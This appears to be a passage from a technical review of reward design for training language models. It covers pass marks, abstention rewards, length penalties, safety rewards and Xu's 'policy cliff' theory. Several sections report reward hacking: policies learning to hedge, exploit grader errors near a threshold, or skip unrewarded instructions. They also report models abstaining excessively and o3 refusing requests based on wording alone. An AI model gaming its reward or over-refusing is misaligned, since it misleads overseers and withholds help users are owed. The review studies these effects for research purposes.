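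Matrenok and colleagues tested these rewards on OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, training with $k$ above 1 usually gave a smaller gain than ordinary training on the first attempt, but a larger one when the model had many attempts. They found the same pattern for Qwen3-4B on hard programming problems. On mathematics, their method also matched an existing pass@k algorithm while sampling only one new answer per prompt, whereas the existing algorithm needs at least $k$.

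These results do not carry over directly to learned rewards. When a program passes more tests, its higher score reflects a better program unless the tests are faulty, so it makes sense to reward the best attempts more strongly. With a preference model, the same curve would give the most weight to the scores most likely to be wrong. The version based on reference answers would reduce this problem, because a garbled string with an enormous score would earn no more than any other answer that beat all the reference answers.

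## Pass marks, bands and cut-offs in the reward

A curve such as PAR's gives less and less extra reward for each further gain in quality. With a pass mark, a gain in quality changes the reward only when it lifts the response over the mark, and the response then earns the full reward. Developers routinely use steps like this, for example to score whether a program passes its tests, whether a response fits within a length limit, or whether a safety grader accepts a reply.

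### What a pass mark encourages

A pass mark rewards variable quality when a policy's average answer falls below the mark, and consistent quality when the average is above it. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, the pass mark is 0.7, and the quality of a policy's answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0.65. If the standard deviation is 0.02, about 0.6% of the answers pass. If it is 0.10, 31% pass, although the average answer is no better. Even if the more variable policy's mean fell to 0.60, 16% of its answers would still pass. With a mean of 0.75, 99% of answers pass at the smaller standard deviation and 69% at the larger.

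The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows where training would end up. Suppose the reference model's answers have a mean quality of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the pass mark is 0.7, and β is 0.05. A reward of 1 for passing then multiplies the odds of a pass by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so the best policy practically always passes. Passing answers keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, as answers above a hard ceiling do, and the reference model produces far more answers just above 0.7 than near 1. The table compares this policy with the best policy for a reward equal to the quality itself.

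| Policy | Average quality | Answers below 0.7 | Answers above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.65 | 69% | 0.6% |
| Best policy for the pass mark | 0.76 | 0% | 2% |
| Best policy for reward equal to quality | 0.84 | 7% | 26% |

These figures are derived, not measured. They show that a pass mark isn't always the worse choice. It almost eliminates failures but gives up most of the possible improvement above the line, which may be a good tradeoff if an answer worth 0.69 really is useless.

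Without a KL penalty, nothing keeps the passing answers in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that every policy that always passes earns the maximum reward, whether it spreads its probability over all the valid answers or repeats a single one.

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a pass mark directly in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, using images instead of language. They trained a network to draw a box around the object in a photograph and scored each box from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. They trained one policy on the full score and two others only on whether the overlap exceeded a pass mark, 0.5 for one and 0.75 for the other. The table gives the approximate share of test images on which each policy's box exceeded a given overlap.

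| Reward used in training | Overlap above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| Pass mark at 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Pass mark at 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |

Training on each pass mark worked as well as training on the full overlap score when results were judged at that mark, but worse at higher marks. Sampling more boxes per image didn't remove the difference, because the pass-mark reward no longer contained the missing information. The comparison is fairly well controlled, since the training method for the full score reduces to the method for the pass marks when a reward has only two values. It doesn't show how much a chat model would lose, because overlap is measured exactly, while a learned reward's distinctions between good and excellent answers are partly error.

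### A line that is too high

A pass mark that almost no answer reaches provides very little training signal. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers passed under a strict pass/fail reward. Answers with a rubric score of 0.92 out of 1 received zero, the same as the worst answers. The project used GRPO with groups of six, so at least 979 of every 1,000 groups contained no pass and produced no update. Under two graded versions of the reward, 62% of answers received a reward above zero.

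A policy can get stuck this way permanently. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) points out that a policy that always gives the same wrong answer earns zero every time, so there is no gradient to change it.

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) varied the pass mark. Its model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to estimate a hidden preference, expressed as a list of numbers, and earned a reward if its estimate was similar enough to the truth. With PPO, the final score was 55.3 at a similarity threshold of 0.85, 33.7 at 0.90 and 4.3 at 0.95. The name of the measure suggests that the final test used the same threshold as training, in which case part of this fall comes from a harder test. The drop to 4.3 still fits the paper's explanation that passes became too rare to learn from.

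Partial credit is the usual remedy. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a reward of 1 for passing every test with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. In its main runs, with a 7-billion-parameter model and GRPO, partial credit sped up early learning. By the end, the policy trained with partial credit did slightly better on the first attempt but worse when given many attempts, and the two policies solved nearly the same problems. This makes sense if a program's value also jumps when it passes every test. A program that passes nine tests out of ten is still broken, so partial credit helps a policy learn to pass them all but adds little once it can.

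### How an error penalty sets a confidence threshold

A reward with three levels lets the model say that it doesn't know. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs a penalty $P$. A model whose answer is right with probability $c$ can expect $c - (1-c)P$ from answering. If the designer sets the penalty to $P = t/(1-t)$, this becomes

$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t},$$

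which is positive only when $c$ exceeds $t$. The penalty therefore creates a threshold in behaviour, although the expected reward changes smoothly with confidence.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes that benchmarks state such a target in their instructions. In ordinary right-or-wrong grading, an error scores no lower than a blank, so the threshold is zero and even a guess with a 1% chance of success is worth making. For the paper's suggested targets of 50%, 75% and 90%, the formula gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9 (the paper prints 2 for the middle one, which would put the threshold at 67%). A model that is 80% sure can expect +0.6 from answering at the first target, +0.2 at the second and −1.0 at the third. If the prompt states the target, the best rule is always to answer when confidence exceeds it.

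The same calculation works for any three rewards. If a correct answer earns $a$, abstaining earns $b$ and an error earns $e$, answering pays when

$$c > \frac{b-e}{a-e}.$$

Multiplying all three rewards by ten, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the threshold. Rewarding abstention has the same effect as a harsher penalty for errors. According to *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a reward of ρ for abstaining, combined with a penalty of λ for errors, is equivalent to no reward for abstaining and a penalty of $(\lambda+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. For example, a reward of 0.5 for abstaining with no penalty for errors is equivalent to a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50%.

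### Three-level rewards in training

Training experiments confirm the direction of the effect. *TruthRL* (2025) compared a right-or-wrong reward with one that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for an error. Abstention quickly fell almost to zero under the two-level reward, while the three-level reward preserved a meaningful amount of it. Abstention rose in groups that contained only errors and abstentions, and fell in groups with at least one correct answer, which is roughly what a designer would want. *TIAR* (2026) reports that three-level rewards reduced hallucinations, meaning confident false answers, by 19.1% in earlier work by Wei and colleagues.

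*TIAR* also describes a scheme by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a risk level $t$ and abstaining earns $2t-1$. If correct answers earn 1 and errors −1, the threshold in the formula above is $t$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that this reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate values cut errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

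*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a more extreme scheme, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for an error. The formula then puts the threshold at 100%, so a policy that only maximized reward would lose nothing by never answering. In practice, Qwen3-8B went from rarely abstaining to abstaining on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a trivia benchmark, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The paper's explanation is that the model can most easily earn the reward with minimal change by keeping its confident answers and abstaining on the doubtful ones.

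The best-policy formula is consistent with this explanation. With β = 0.05, this reward multiplies the odds of giving an answer by $e^{-(1-c)/0.05}$, where c is the chance that the answer is right. The multiplier is 0.82 when that chance is 99% and about 0.00005 when it is 50%. So with the KL penalty, a reward that never favours answering can still produce a policy that filters answers by confidence, and how strictly it filters depends on β.

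| Reward scheme | Correct | Abstain | Error | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| *TruthRL* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Kalai and colleagues, 90% target | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

The thresholds in the last column are derived theoretically. The experiments show that models abstain more when the reward favours it, but not that they switch from answering to abstaining at the predicted confidence level.

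A threshold also depends on the model's current ability, which training is supposed to improve. A model that solves 20% of its problems should abstain on most of them under a penalty of 1, even if more practice would raise its success rate to 80%. *KARL* (2026) reports this failure with fixed three-level rewards and calls it the abstention trap. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only errors and abstentions, so the policy learns to abstain before it learns to solve the problems. Once it abstains every time, all its rewards are 0 and no update can make it attempt problems again.

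*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* found something similar in models with a strict length limit. A model can avoid the penalty for errors by reaching the limit without submitting an answer, and training with the penalty produced longer attempts, more truncation and fewer correct submissions. A plain right-or-wrong reward gives no update in groups that contain only errors and blanks, so it never trains the model to stop trying. The paper's method therefore leaves the penalty out of training and uses a separate step at deployment to choose which answers to submit.

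GRPO complicates the threshold further, because group normalisation cancels the size of a penalty in any group with only two distinct rewards. A group of errors and abstentions gets the same advantages whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. The size matters only when all three outcomes occur in the same group. In a group with one correct answer, two abstentions and one error, a penalty of 1 gives the abstentions an advantage of 0, while a penalty of 9 raises it to +0.49.

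Suppose that a policy usually abstains and a group of eight contains a single answer. That answer gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. For such a policy, answering has a positive expected value whenever confidence exceeds 50%, even if the designer chose a penalty of 9 to require 90%. This derivation suggests that anyone who wants a particular threshold should not divide by the group's standard deviation.

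### Length limits

Models that reason at length need some limit on their output, and the simplest limit is a hard cut-off. The software stops the model at the limit and, if there is no final answer yet, scores the attempt as wrong. A model that needs one more token than the limit allows can therefore lose the entire reward, even if its reasoning up to that point was sound.

The paper that introduced the DAPO algorithm, *DAPO* (2025), replaces the cut-off with a slope. For a response of $L$ tokens, it adds the following to the reward for correctness:

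$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0, & L \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - L}{4{,}096}, & 16{,}384 < L \le 20{,}480 \\[6pt] -1, & L > 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, before the length penalty. A correct answer of 17,408 tokens therefore earns 0.75 in total, and one of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. At 20,480 tokens, where generation stops, a correct answer earns 0, which is still better than a short wrong answer. A truncated attempt with no answer would earn −2, so the slope still leaves a drop of 2 points at the limit. With the slope, though, a policy that drifts towards the limit starts to lose reward some 4,000 tokens before it gets there.

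The *DAPO* experiments used Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, averaging over 32 attempts. The changes were cumulative:

| Training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring truncated attempts | 36 |
| + a looser upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + sloping length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + replacing groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

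Ignoring truncated attempts added 6 points, twice as much as the slope added later. This supports the view that the harm came from punishing good reasoning for its length. But each gain depends on the order in which the team added the changes, and the table has no run that replaces the hard cut-off directly with the slope.

*VL Norm* (2025), however, found that neither device helped a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. Ignoring truncated attempts produced the longest responses, while the slope produced the shortest and limited exploration. *DARTS* (2026) found that a heavier length penalty lowered performance by 2% to 7% across its tasks. So although a slope is gentler than a cut-off, it still penalises reasoning that some problems need. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) proposes penalising long correct answers to easy questions, with little or no penalty for hard ones.

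The effect of the sloped length penalty depends on the rest of the reward. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) adapts the penalty for agents that earn 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because this gap is 1 point instead of 2, the paper halves the penalty to keep the same balance. Otherwise, a correct answer at the end of the window would earn 0, the same as a short failure. *ReSPO* (2026) keeps the original weights but sets the limit at 8,192 tokens with the same 4,096-token window, so its penalty begins halfway to the limit.

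Group normalisation can turn the slope back into a step. Suppose all sixteen answers in a group are correct and one runs 41 tokens into the window, for a penalty of 0.01. That answer gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as if its penalty were 1. *DAPO* avoids this case because it drops groups in which every answer is correct, regardless of length. Plain GRPO keeps those groups, so adding the slope to it would leave the problem in place.

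### Partial credit when every answer fails

When every answer in a group fails, GRPO with graded rewards gives the least bad one a positive advantage, because it scores above the group's average. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions is correct. The model rates both solutions, and its reward is 1 or 0.5 if it rates the correct one higher and −1 or −2 otherwise. In one group the average reward was −1.125, so a judgement that favoured the wrong solution and earned −1 had an advantage of +0.125 before any division by the standard deviation.

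A group with seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 has an average of −1.125. Subtracting this average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the seven wrong judgements an advantage of +0.38 each and the worst an advantage of −2.65. In a batch from early in training, 18% of the judgements were wrong but had positive advantages.

Garg and colleagues' method, CoRPO, never lets the comparison point fall below a minimum for correctness, which they set at 0:

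$$A_i = r_i - \max(0,\ \mu).$$

The wrong judgement in the example then gets −1. Once a group's average rises above 0, the method works like GRPO without the division, and it compares correct answers with one another.

One model was trained to judge code and another to judge mathematics, and each was tested on both. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
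|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it trained on and slightly better on the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that it generalises better, but the test sets had only 196 coding and 157 mathematics examples, and a difference of 1.5 points is small for sets of that size.

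Theory also gives a reason to doubt that the sign of the advantage matters so much. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged. If a policy is so weak that every group averages below 0, CoRPO always subtracts 0, and its average update has the same direction as if it had subtracted the group's mean. Over many samples, both methods make a −1 answer more likely if the policy's other answers mostly earn −2. The methods differ in noise, in how they interact with clipping and in how they treat groups near the threshold, and any of these differences could affect a real run.

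A designer who doesn't want the policy to prefer one failure to another can give both the same reward. But sometimes the preference is useful. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) trains on mathematics with a reward of −2 for a response without a final answer in the required format, −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a correct one. In a group with no correct answers, the policy learns to use the format, which it needs before a checker can reward it for anything else. Partial credit becomes a problem when it rewards something that doesn't lead towards success.

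*GOPO* (2026), by contrast, keeps only the order of the rewards within a group. The best answer gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest get evenly spaced values in between. The paper claims this improves GRPO on tasks that no program can check. Using only the order removes the influence of a single huge score, but it also turns rewards of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 into −2, 0 and +2, so the method gives noise at least as much weight as group normalisation does.

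### Safety rewards that grow with severity

Safety training has traditionally used a sharp cut-off, with the model learning to comply fully with requests the developer considers acceptable and to refuse the rest outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI replaced this approach when it trained GPT-5. The paper gives the example of a request for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge at a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when slightly different wording made it sound malicious, even though the information requested was the same.

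The new reward grades the response instead of the request. One reward model gives a helpfulness score $h$ and another a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the total is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A response that follows the policy gets $s = 1$. Minor or borderline violations get values between 0 and 1, and severe or definite violations get 0. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safe alternative.

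Suppose, using invented scores, that a detailed answer to a borderline request has helpfulness $h = 0.9$ and safety $s = 0.5$, for a reward of 0.45. A general overview with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.60, and a bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ gets 0.10, so the overview gets the highest reward. A response with a safety score of 0.5 has to be twice as helpful as a fully safe one to get the same reward, and a response with a safety score of 0.25 has to be four times as helpful.

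Because the reward is a product, it is flat in two places. A dangerous answer and a safe but useless one both earn 0, so a refusal scores higher than a dangerous answer only to the extent that it is useful. Every severe violation also scores 0, so the reward is graded for borderline answers but doesn't separate a serious violation from a catastrophic one. Both effects follow from the formula, and Yuan and colleagues don't report either as a problem in practice.

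Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, using an automatic grader. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on the others. Its safe responses to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. They note in a footnote that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, but argue that these extra failures are probably minor.

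Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful | Fall in clearly unsafe ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, controlled | 87% | 30% | – |
| Safe-completions, controlled | 90% | 53% | 33% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% | – |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% | 50% |

The remaining failures were also less severe. On prompts about biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. But these two models differ in much more than their safety rewards, so the controlled pair is better evidence.

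Even the controlled experiment tests several changes together. The safe-completion model first learned from examples of three kinds of response (a direct answer, a restricted answer and a refusal with alternatives), and its reward function rewarded indirect help as well as grading severity. A run with the same helpfulness score and a safety score of only 0 or 1 would isolate the effect of the grading, but Yuan and colleagues don't report one. Much of the gain in helpfulness quite possibly comes from rewarding good refusals.

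The approach keeps some boundaries. OpenAI's policy still requires a refusal when a user states an intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) argues for keeping the line between answering and refusing while making refusals more explanatory and constructive.

### When steps are better than slopes

The case for putting steps in the reward rests on errors in the reward model's scores. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, asked several reward models to score answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One of them, Skywork V1, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Farah scored slightly below a player who won nothing that year. Both winners are correct answers, so the 18-point gap between them reflects something other than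 correctness, perhaps fame, which a policy can learn to exploit.

To fix this, they merge scores that the reward model can't reliably tell apart. They run the model four times on each answer, randomly switching off 2% of its internal units each time, and use the variation to estimate how uncertain each score is. Answers whose scores probably lie within a set distance of one another form a cluster, and each cluster gets a whole-number reward according to its rank. If all the answers to a prompt fall into one cluster, their rewards are equal, so group normalisation has no small differences to magnify and GRPO makes no update.

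On a benchmark of prompts with several equally good answers, merging made Skywork V1 treat 52.5% of equal pairs as ties, up from 42.4%, but it clearly separated good answers from bad less often, 97.4% of the time instead of 99.2%. For another model, GRM, the drop was much larger relative to the gain. Its rate of treating equal pairs as ties rose from 41% to 79%, while its rate of clearly separating good answers from bad fell from 97% to 83%.

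Viswanathan and colleagues then deliberately trained flawed reward models. In one version, 80% of the training comparisons favoured following instructions and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores learned to hedge in nearly every clause and got worse at the task. A policy trained on merged scores hedged less and remained capable at the task. Clipping the scores worked well when only 10% of the comparisons favoured hedging but failed badly at 20%.

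They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four public reward models and two strengths of KL penalty. Across 24 comparisons on mathematics and instruction-following, merging improved 10 by more than one standard deviation and produced no significant losses. With only three runs per setting, though, large losses could go undetected. In one case, average accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run failed, but the spread between runs was too wide for the fall to count as significant. All the experiments used one base model and GRPO, the algorithm in which merging has the most noise to remove.

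Two other studies also found benefits from coarser rewards. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains models for empathetic conversation, started with the same kind of continuous reward as PAR. With a scalar reward model, replacing the continuous reward with discrete values improved results and delayed reward hacking. Garg and colleagues compared the four-value scale with a scale of 0 to 10 for their judging task. On the subject they trained on, the four-value scale raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%, though the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 85% to 83%. On the other subject, average accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points.

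These findings are consistent with the box-drawing experiment. A step discards differences in the score, which is harmful when the differences are real and helpful when they are mostly error. Viswanathan and colleagues' theory assumes that quality comes in a few distinct classes, as it does for the Wimbledon question, but that assumption is much less natural for an essay.

Rubrics offer a compromise. A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met, and the reward is the total. Each judgement is simple, and with twenty equal criteria it changes the reward by only 0.05, so no single boundary decides the whole reward. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compared three rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B: right or wrong, a single overall rating, and a rubric. The first gave too little signal, the second was noisy, and the rubric produced the best results on MMLU-Pro,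 a test of knowledge and reasoning. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), every method that used a rubric written for the specific question did better on medical questions than the methods without one, including a single rating from a grader given a reference answer.

More criteria are not always better. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the size of its rubrics:

| Rubric size | ResearchQA (search) | GPQA (reasoning) | MMLU-Pro (reasoning) |
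|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 70.2 | 57.0 | 77.5 |
| Medium | 62.2 | 52.0 | 74.0 |
| Large | 70.3 | 55.5 | 71.3 |
| Extra large | 71.9 | 54.0 | 73.3 |

The paper concludes that search tasks benefit from broad rubrics and reasoning tasks from compact ones. Its figures support the claim about reasoning better than the claim about search, since the medium rubric did worst on ResearchQA and the compact one nearly matched the large one. The best rubric size may also depend on the grader. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that weaker graders need more precise criteria, while stronger ones can use coarser descriptions.

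Steps also help graders agree, but only on answers away from the boundaries. Suppose the pass mark is 0.7 and two graders each judge quality with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.05. They reach the same verdict 96% of the time on an answer worth 0.80, but only half the time on one worth 0.70. Small errors are also easier to exploit near the pass mark. Fooling the grader by 0.02 adds nothing to the reward for an answer worth 0.90, but it can earn the full reward for one worth 0.69. Scoring errors therefore matter most near the pass mark, and training leaves many answers just above it, as the earlier calculation showed.

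The best place for a boundary is a gap in quality that few answers fall into. In Viswanathan and colleagues' model, the ideal threshold lies midway between the average scores of two neighbouring classes. A fixed threshold may stop being ideal as the policy's answers change during training. Their method avoids this by forming new clusters for each batch of answers.

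## Why a small change in reward can flip the best policy

A pass mark turns a small change in an answer's quality into a large change in its reward. Even without a pass mark, a small change to the reward can make the best policy change abruptly. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu proves when this can and can't happen.

### Values change smoothly, but choices don't

Xu treats writing as a series of choices in which the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The value of a token is the highest total reward that the policy can collect after choosing it. A reward that arrives $k$ tokens later is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount $\gamma$ is below 1.

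Suppose a revision changes the reward at every step by at most ε. The best total can then change by at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots$, which adds up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Writing $Q$ for the value and $R$ for the reward,

$$\max\,|Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max\,|R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}}|.$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, changing the reward by at most 0.001 per token changes the values by at most 0.1. Preference training usually gives the whole answer one undiscounted score, so the best achievable score changes by no more than the reward does.

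The set of best choices is less stable. Suppose A and B are each worth 1 and C is worth 0.5. If a revision changes each reward by up to 0.01, C stays at least 0.48 behind and cannot become a best choice. But if B gains even slightly more than A, B becomes the only best choice. Xu proves in general that a small revision can abruptly remove a choice from the set of best choices but can't add one that was far behind.

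Xu proves that the best policy changes continuously with the reward if every state has a single best choice under the current reward and all rewards close to it. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so a small enough change in reward doesn't change its best policy at all. If one answer's reward is 0.02 higher than any other's, that answer remains the best as long as no answer's reward changes by 0.01 or more. As a designer gradually adjusts the reward, the best policy stays the same until two choices tie for best, and then it jumps.

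To prove that the best policy can jump, Xu works backwards from the values to the reward. The proof starts with two tied choices and a policy that always picks the first. It raises the value of the second by ε, leaves the values of the other best choices unchanged, and finds the reward function that would produce exactly these values. The new reward differs from the original by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ and makes the second choice the only best one. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, so can the change in reward that switches the policy from always picking the first to always picking the second. A policy that splits probability evenly between tied choices also jumps, moving half of its probability when two choices are tied and 90% when ten are.

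Such a flip barely changes the reward obtained. If two reward functions differ by at most ε on every answer, the best policy for one earns at most 2ε less than the maximum under the other. A flip between near-tied answers therefore does harm only if the answers differ in a way that matters to people but is missing from the reward.

The condition "on every answer" is also hard to meet. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al.) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy whose true reward is far below the best achievable. The main cause is that optimisation leads the policy to answers unlike those in the data. A revision that looks small on a test set may be large on those answers, and then the policy can change drastically even without a tie.

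### Two tied answers and a bonus of 0.01

Suppose a prompt has two good answers with the same reward, and the reference model gives them equally often. Now add a bonus of 0.01 to the first answer's reward. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy weights each answer by the exponential of its reward divided by β, so the bonus multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by $e^{0.01/\beta}$.

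| Objective | Split before the bonus | Split after the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 50 / 50 | 52.5 / 47.5 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 50 / 50 | 73 / 27 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 50 / 50 | nearly 100 / 0 |

In the first row, the even split before the bonus is only a convention, because every split between tied answers earns the same reward. A KL penalty makes the best policy unique. That policy keeps tied answers in the same proportions as the reference model, which is why Xu describes the penalty as a tie-breaker.

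The KL penalty spreads the jump over a range of reward differences a few times as wide as β, but it doesn't remove the sensitivity. A bonus of 0.01 hardly matters at β = 0.1, where it is a tenth of β. At β = 0.001 the same bonus is ten times β, and it changes the policy almost as completely as it would with no penalty.

### Incomplete rewards and deliberate tie-breakers

Xu uses the theory to explain why models ignore instructions that don't affect the reward. Suppose users ask for an answer in JSON, a structured data format, but any correct answer earns a reward of 1, whatever its format. If users value the right format at a further 0.3, a policy that always answers correctly but uses JSON only half the time earns the maximum reward in training, yet is worth 0.15 less to users than one that always uses JSON. Xu calls this kind of policy a "clever slacker". Xu's formal result is that a policy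 can be optimal for the training reward and still fall short of the full aim if, somewhere along its path, it passes over an equally rewarded choice that would have better served the part of the aim the reward leaves out.

Made-up justifications fit the same pattern, because a reward for the final answer alone ties them with sound derivations.

The second use is to break such ties on purpose. With no KL penalty, a bonus of 0.01 for JSON is enough to make it the only best choice, even though users value the format at thirty times that amount. Likewise, a small length penalty leaves only the shortest correct answer as the best choice. This also explains why a model's style may seem to settle abruptly after a designer adds a minor term to the reward.

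A very small bonus works only if the tie is nearly exact. Suppose that writing in JSON lowers the model's accuracy from 80% to 78%. JSON then lowers expected reward by 0.02, which is more than the bonus, so the best policy is to write prose, even though users would give up two points of accuracy for a format they value at 0.3. With a bonus of 0.3, the best policy would have used the right format in both cases. A KL penalty also means that the bonus must be larger to break a tie. At β = 0.05, a bonus of 0.01 moves an even split only to 55%, and reaching 99% requires a bonus of 0.23.

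Xu's main example of a deliberate tie-breaker is a method by Aggarwal and Welleck for controlling how long a model reasons. The prompt states a target length, and the reward is

$$r = 1[\text{correct}] - 0.0003 \times |\text{target length} - \text{actual length}|.$$

The trained models learned to follow the target. At a range of lengths, they also solved more mathematics problems than a baseline that cut off the reasoning at a token limit. The coefficient is small, but the penalty grows with the size of the miss. An answer that misses its target by 100 tokens loses 0.03, one that misses by 1,000 loses 0.3, and one that misses by 3,334 loses more than a correct answer earns. For long answers, the penalty can therefore outweigh correctness, not just break ties between equally correct answers.

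### Entropy regularisation and what it costs

With an entropy bonus (a reward for varied choices) of strength α, the best policy gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, so near-tied tokens get nearly equal shares. Xu proves that for any two reward functions,

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_{\text{new}}, \pi_{\text{old}}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}\,\max\,|R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}}|.$$

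The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of next tokens. The bound holds because the values change by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the change in reward, as they do without the bonus, and, by the exponential formula, this distance is at most $1/(2\alpha)$ times the change in values.

For a single choice with no later steps, γ is 0. At α = 0.1, changing each answer's reward by up to 0.01 can then shift at most 5 percentage points of probability. If two answers are tied, adding 0.01 to the reward of one shifts 2.5 points to it, and also subtracting 0.01 from the reward of the other brings the total shift to almost exactly 5 points.

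The guarantee weakens quickly at realistic settings. At α = 0.001 the limit is 500 percentage points, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 100. With γ = 0.99, a revision of 0.01 at every token gives the same 500-point limit even at α = 0.1. The best policy is always continuous in the mathematical sense, but when the bonus is weak or the answer is long, a small revision can still change it almost completely.

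The second half of the proof also covers the KL penalty, because the reference model's probabilities add a fixed amount to each answer's score. When the reward is a single score for the whole answer, changing each answer's reward by at most ε can shift at most $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$ of the probability. For ε = 0.01, that limit is 10 percentage points at β = 0.05 and 100 at β = 0.005, the value used in the PAR experiments.

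Making the policy stable lowers its average reward, because it then gives some probability to choices that score worse. The loss can be large in language, where there are far more bad answers than good ones. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1, a million others have a reward of 0, and α is 0.1. The best answer is about 22,000 times likelier than any one of the others, but there are so many others that the policy gives the best answer only 2% of the time. A KL penalty of the same strength avoids this problem if the reference model already gives most bad answers little probability. If the reference model gave the good answer half the time, the best policy would give it 99.995% of the time.

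Xu describes the drawback of the entropy bonus as a blurring of the policy's output, and suggests that this could encourage hallucination. A subtly false statement may score only slightly below a true one, and the bonus then gives it a substantial share of the probability.

### How well Xu's evidence supports the theory

Much of Xu's evidence comes from other people's experiments, which Xu reinterprets as policy jumps. Few of these experiments compare two similar rewards, so they fit the account of incomplete rewards better than the theorem about small changes.

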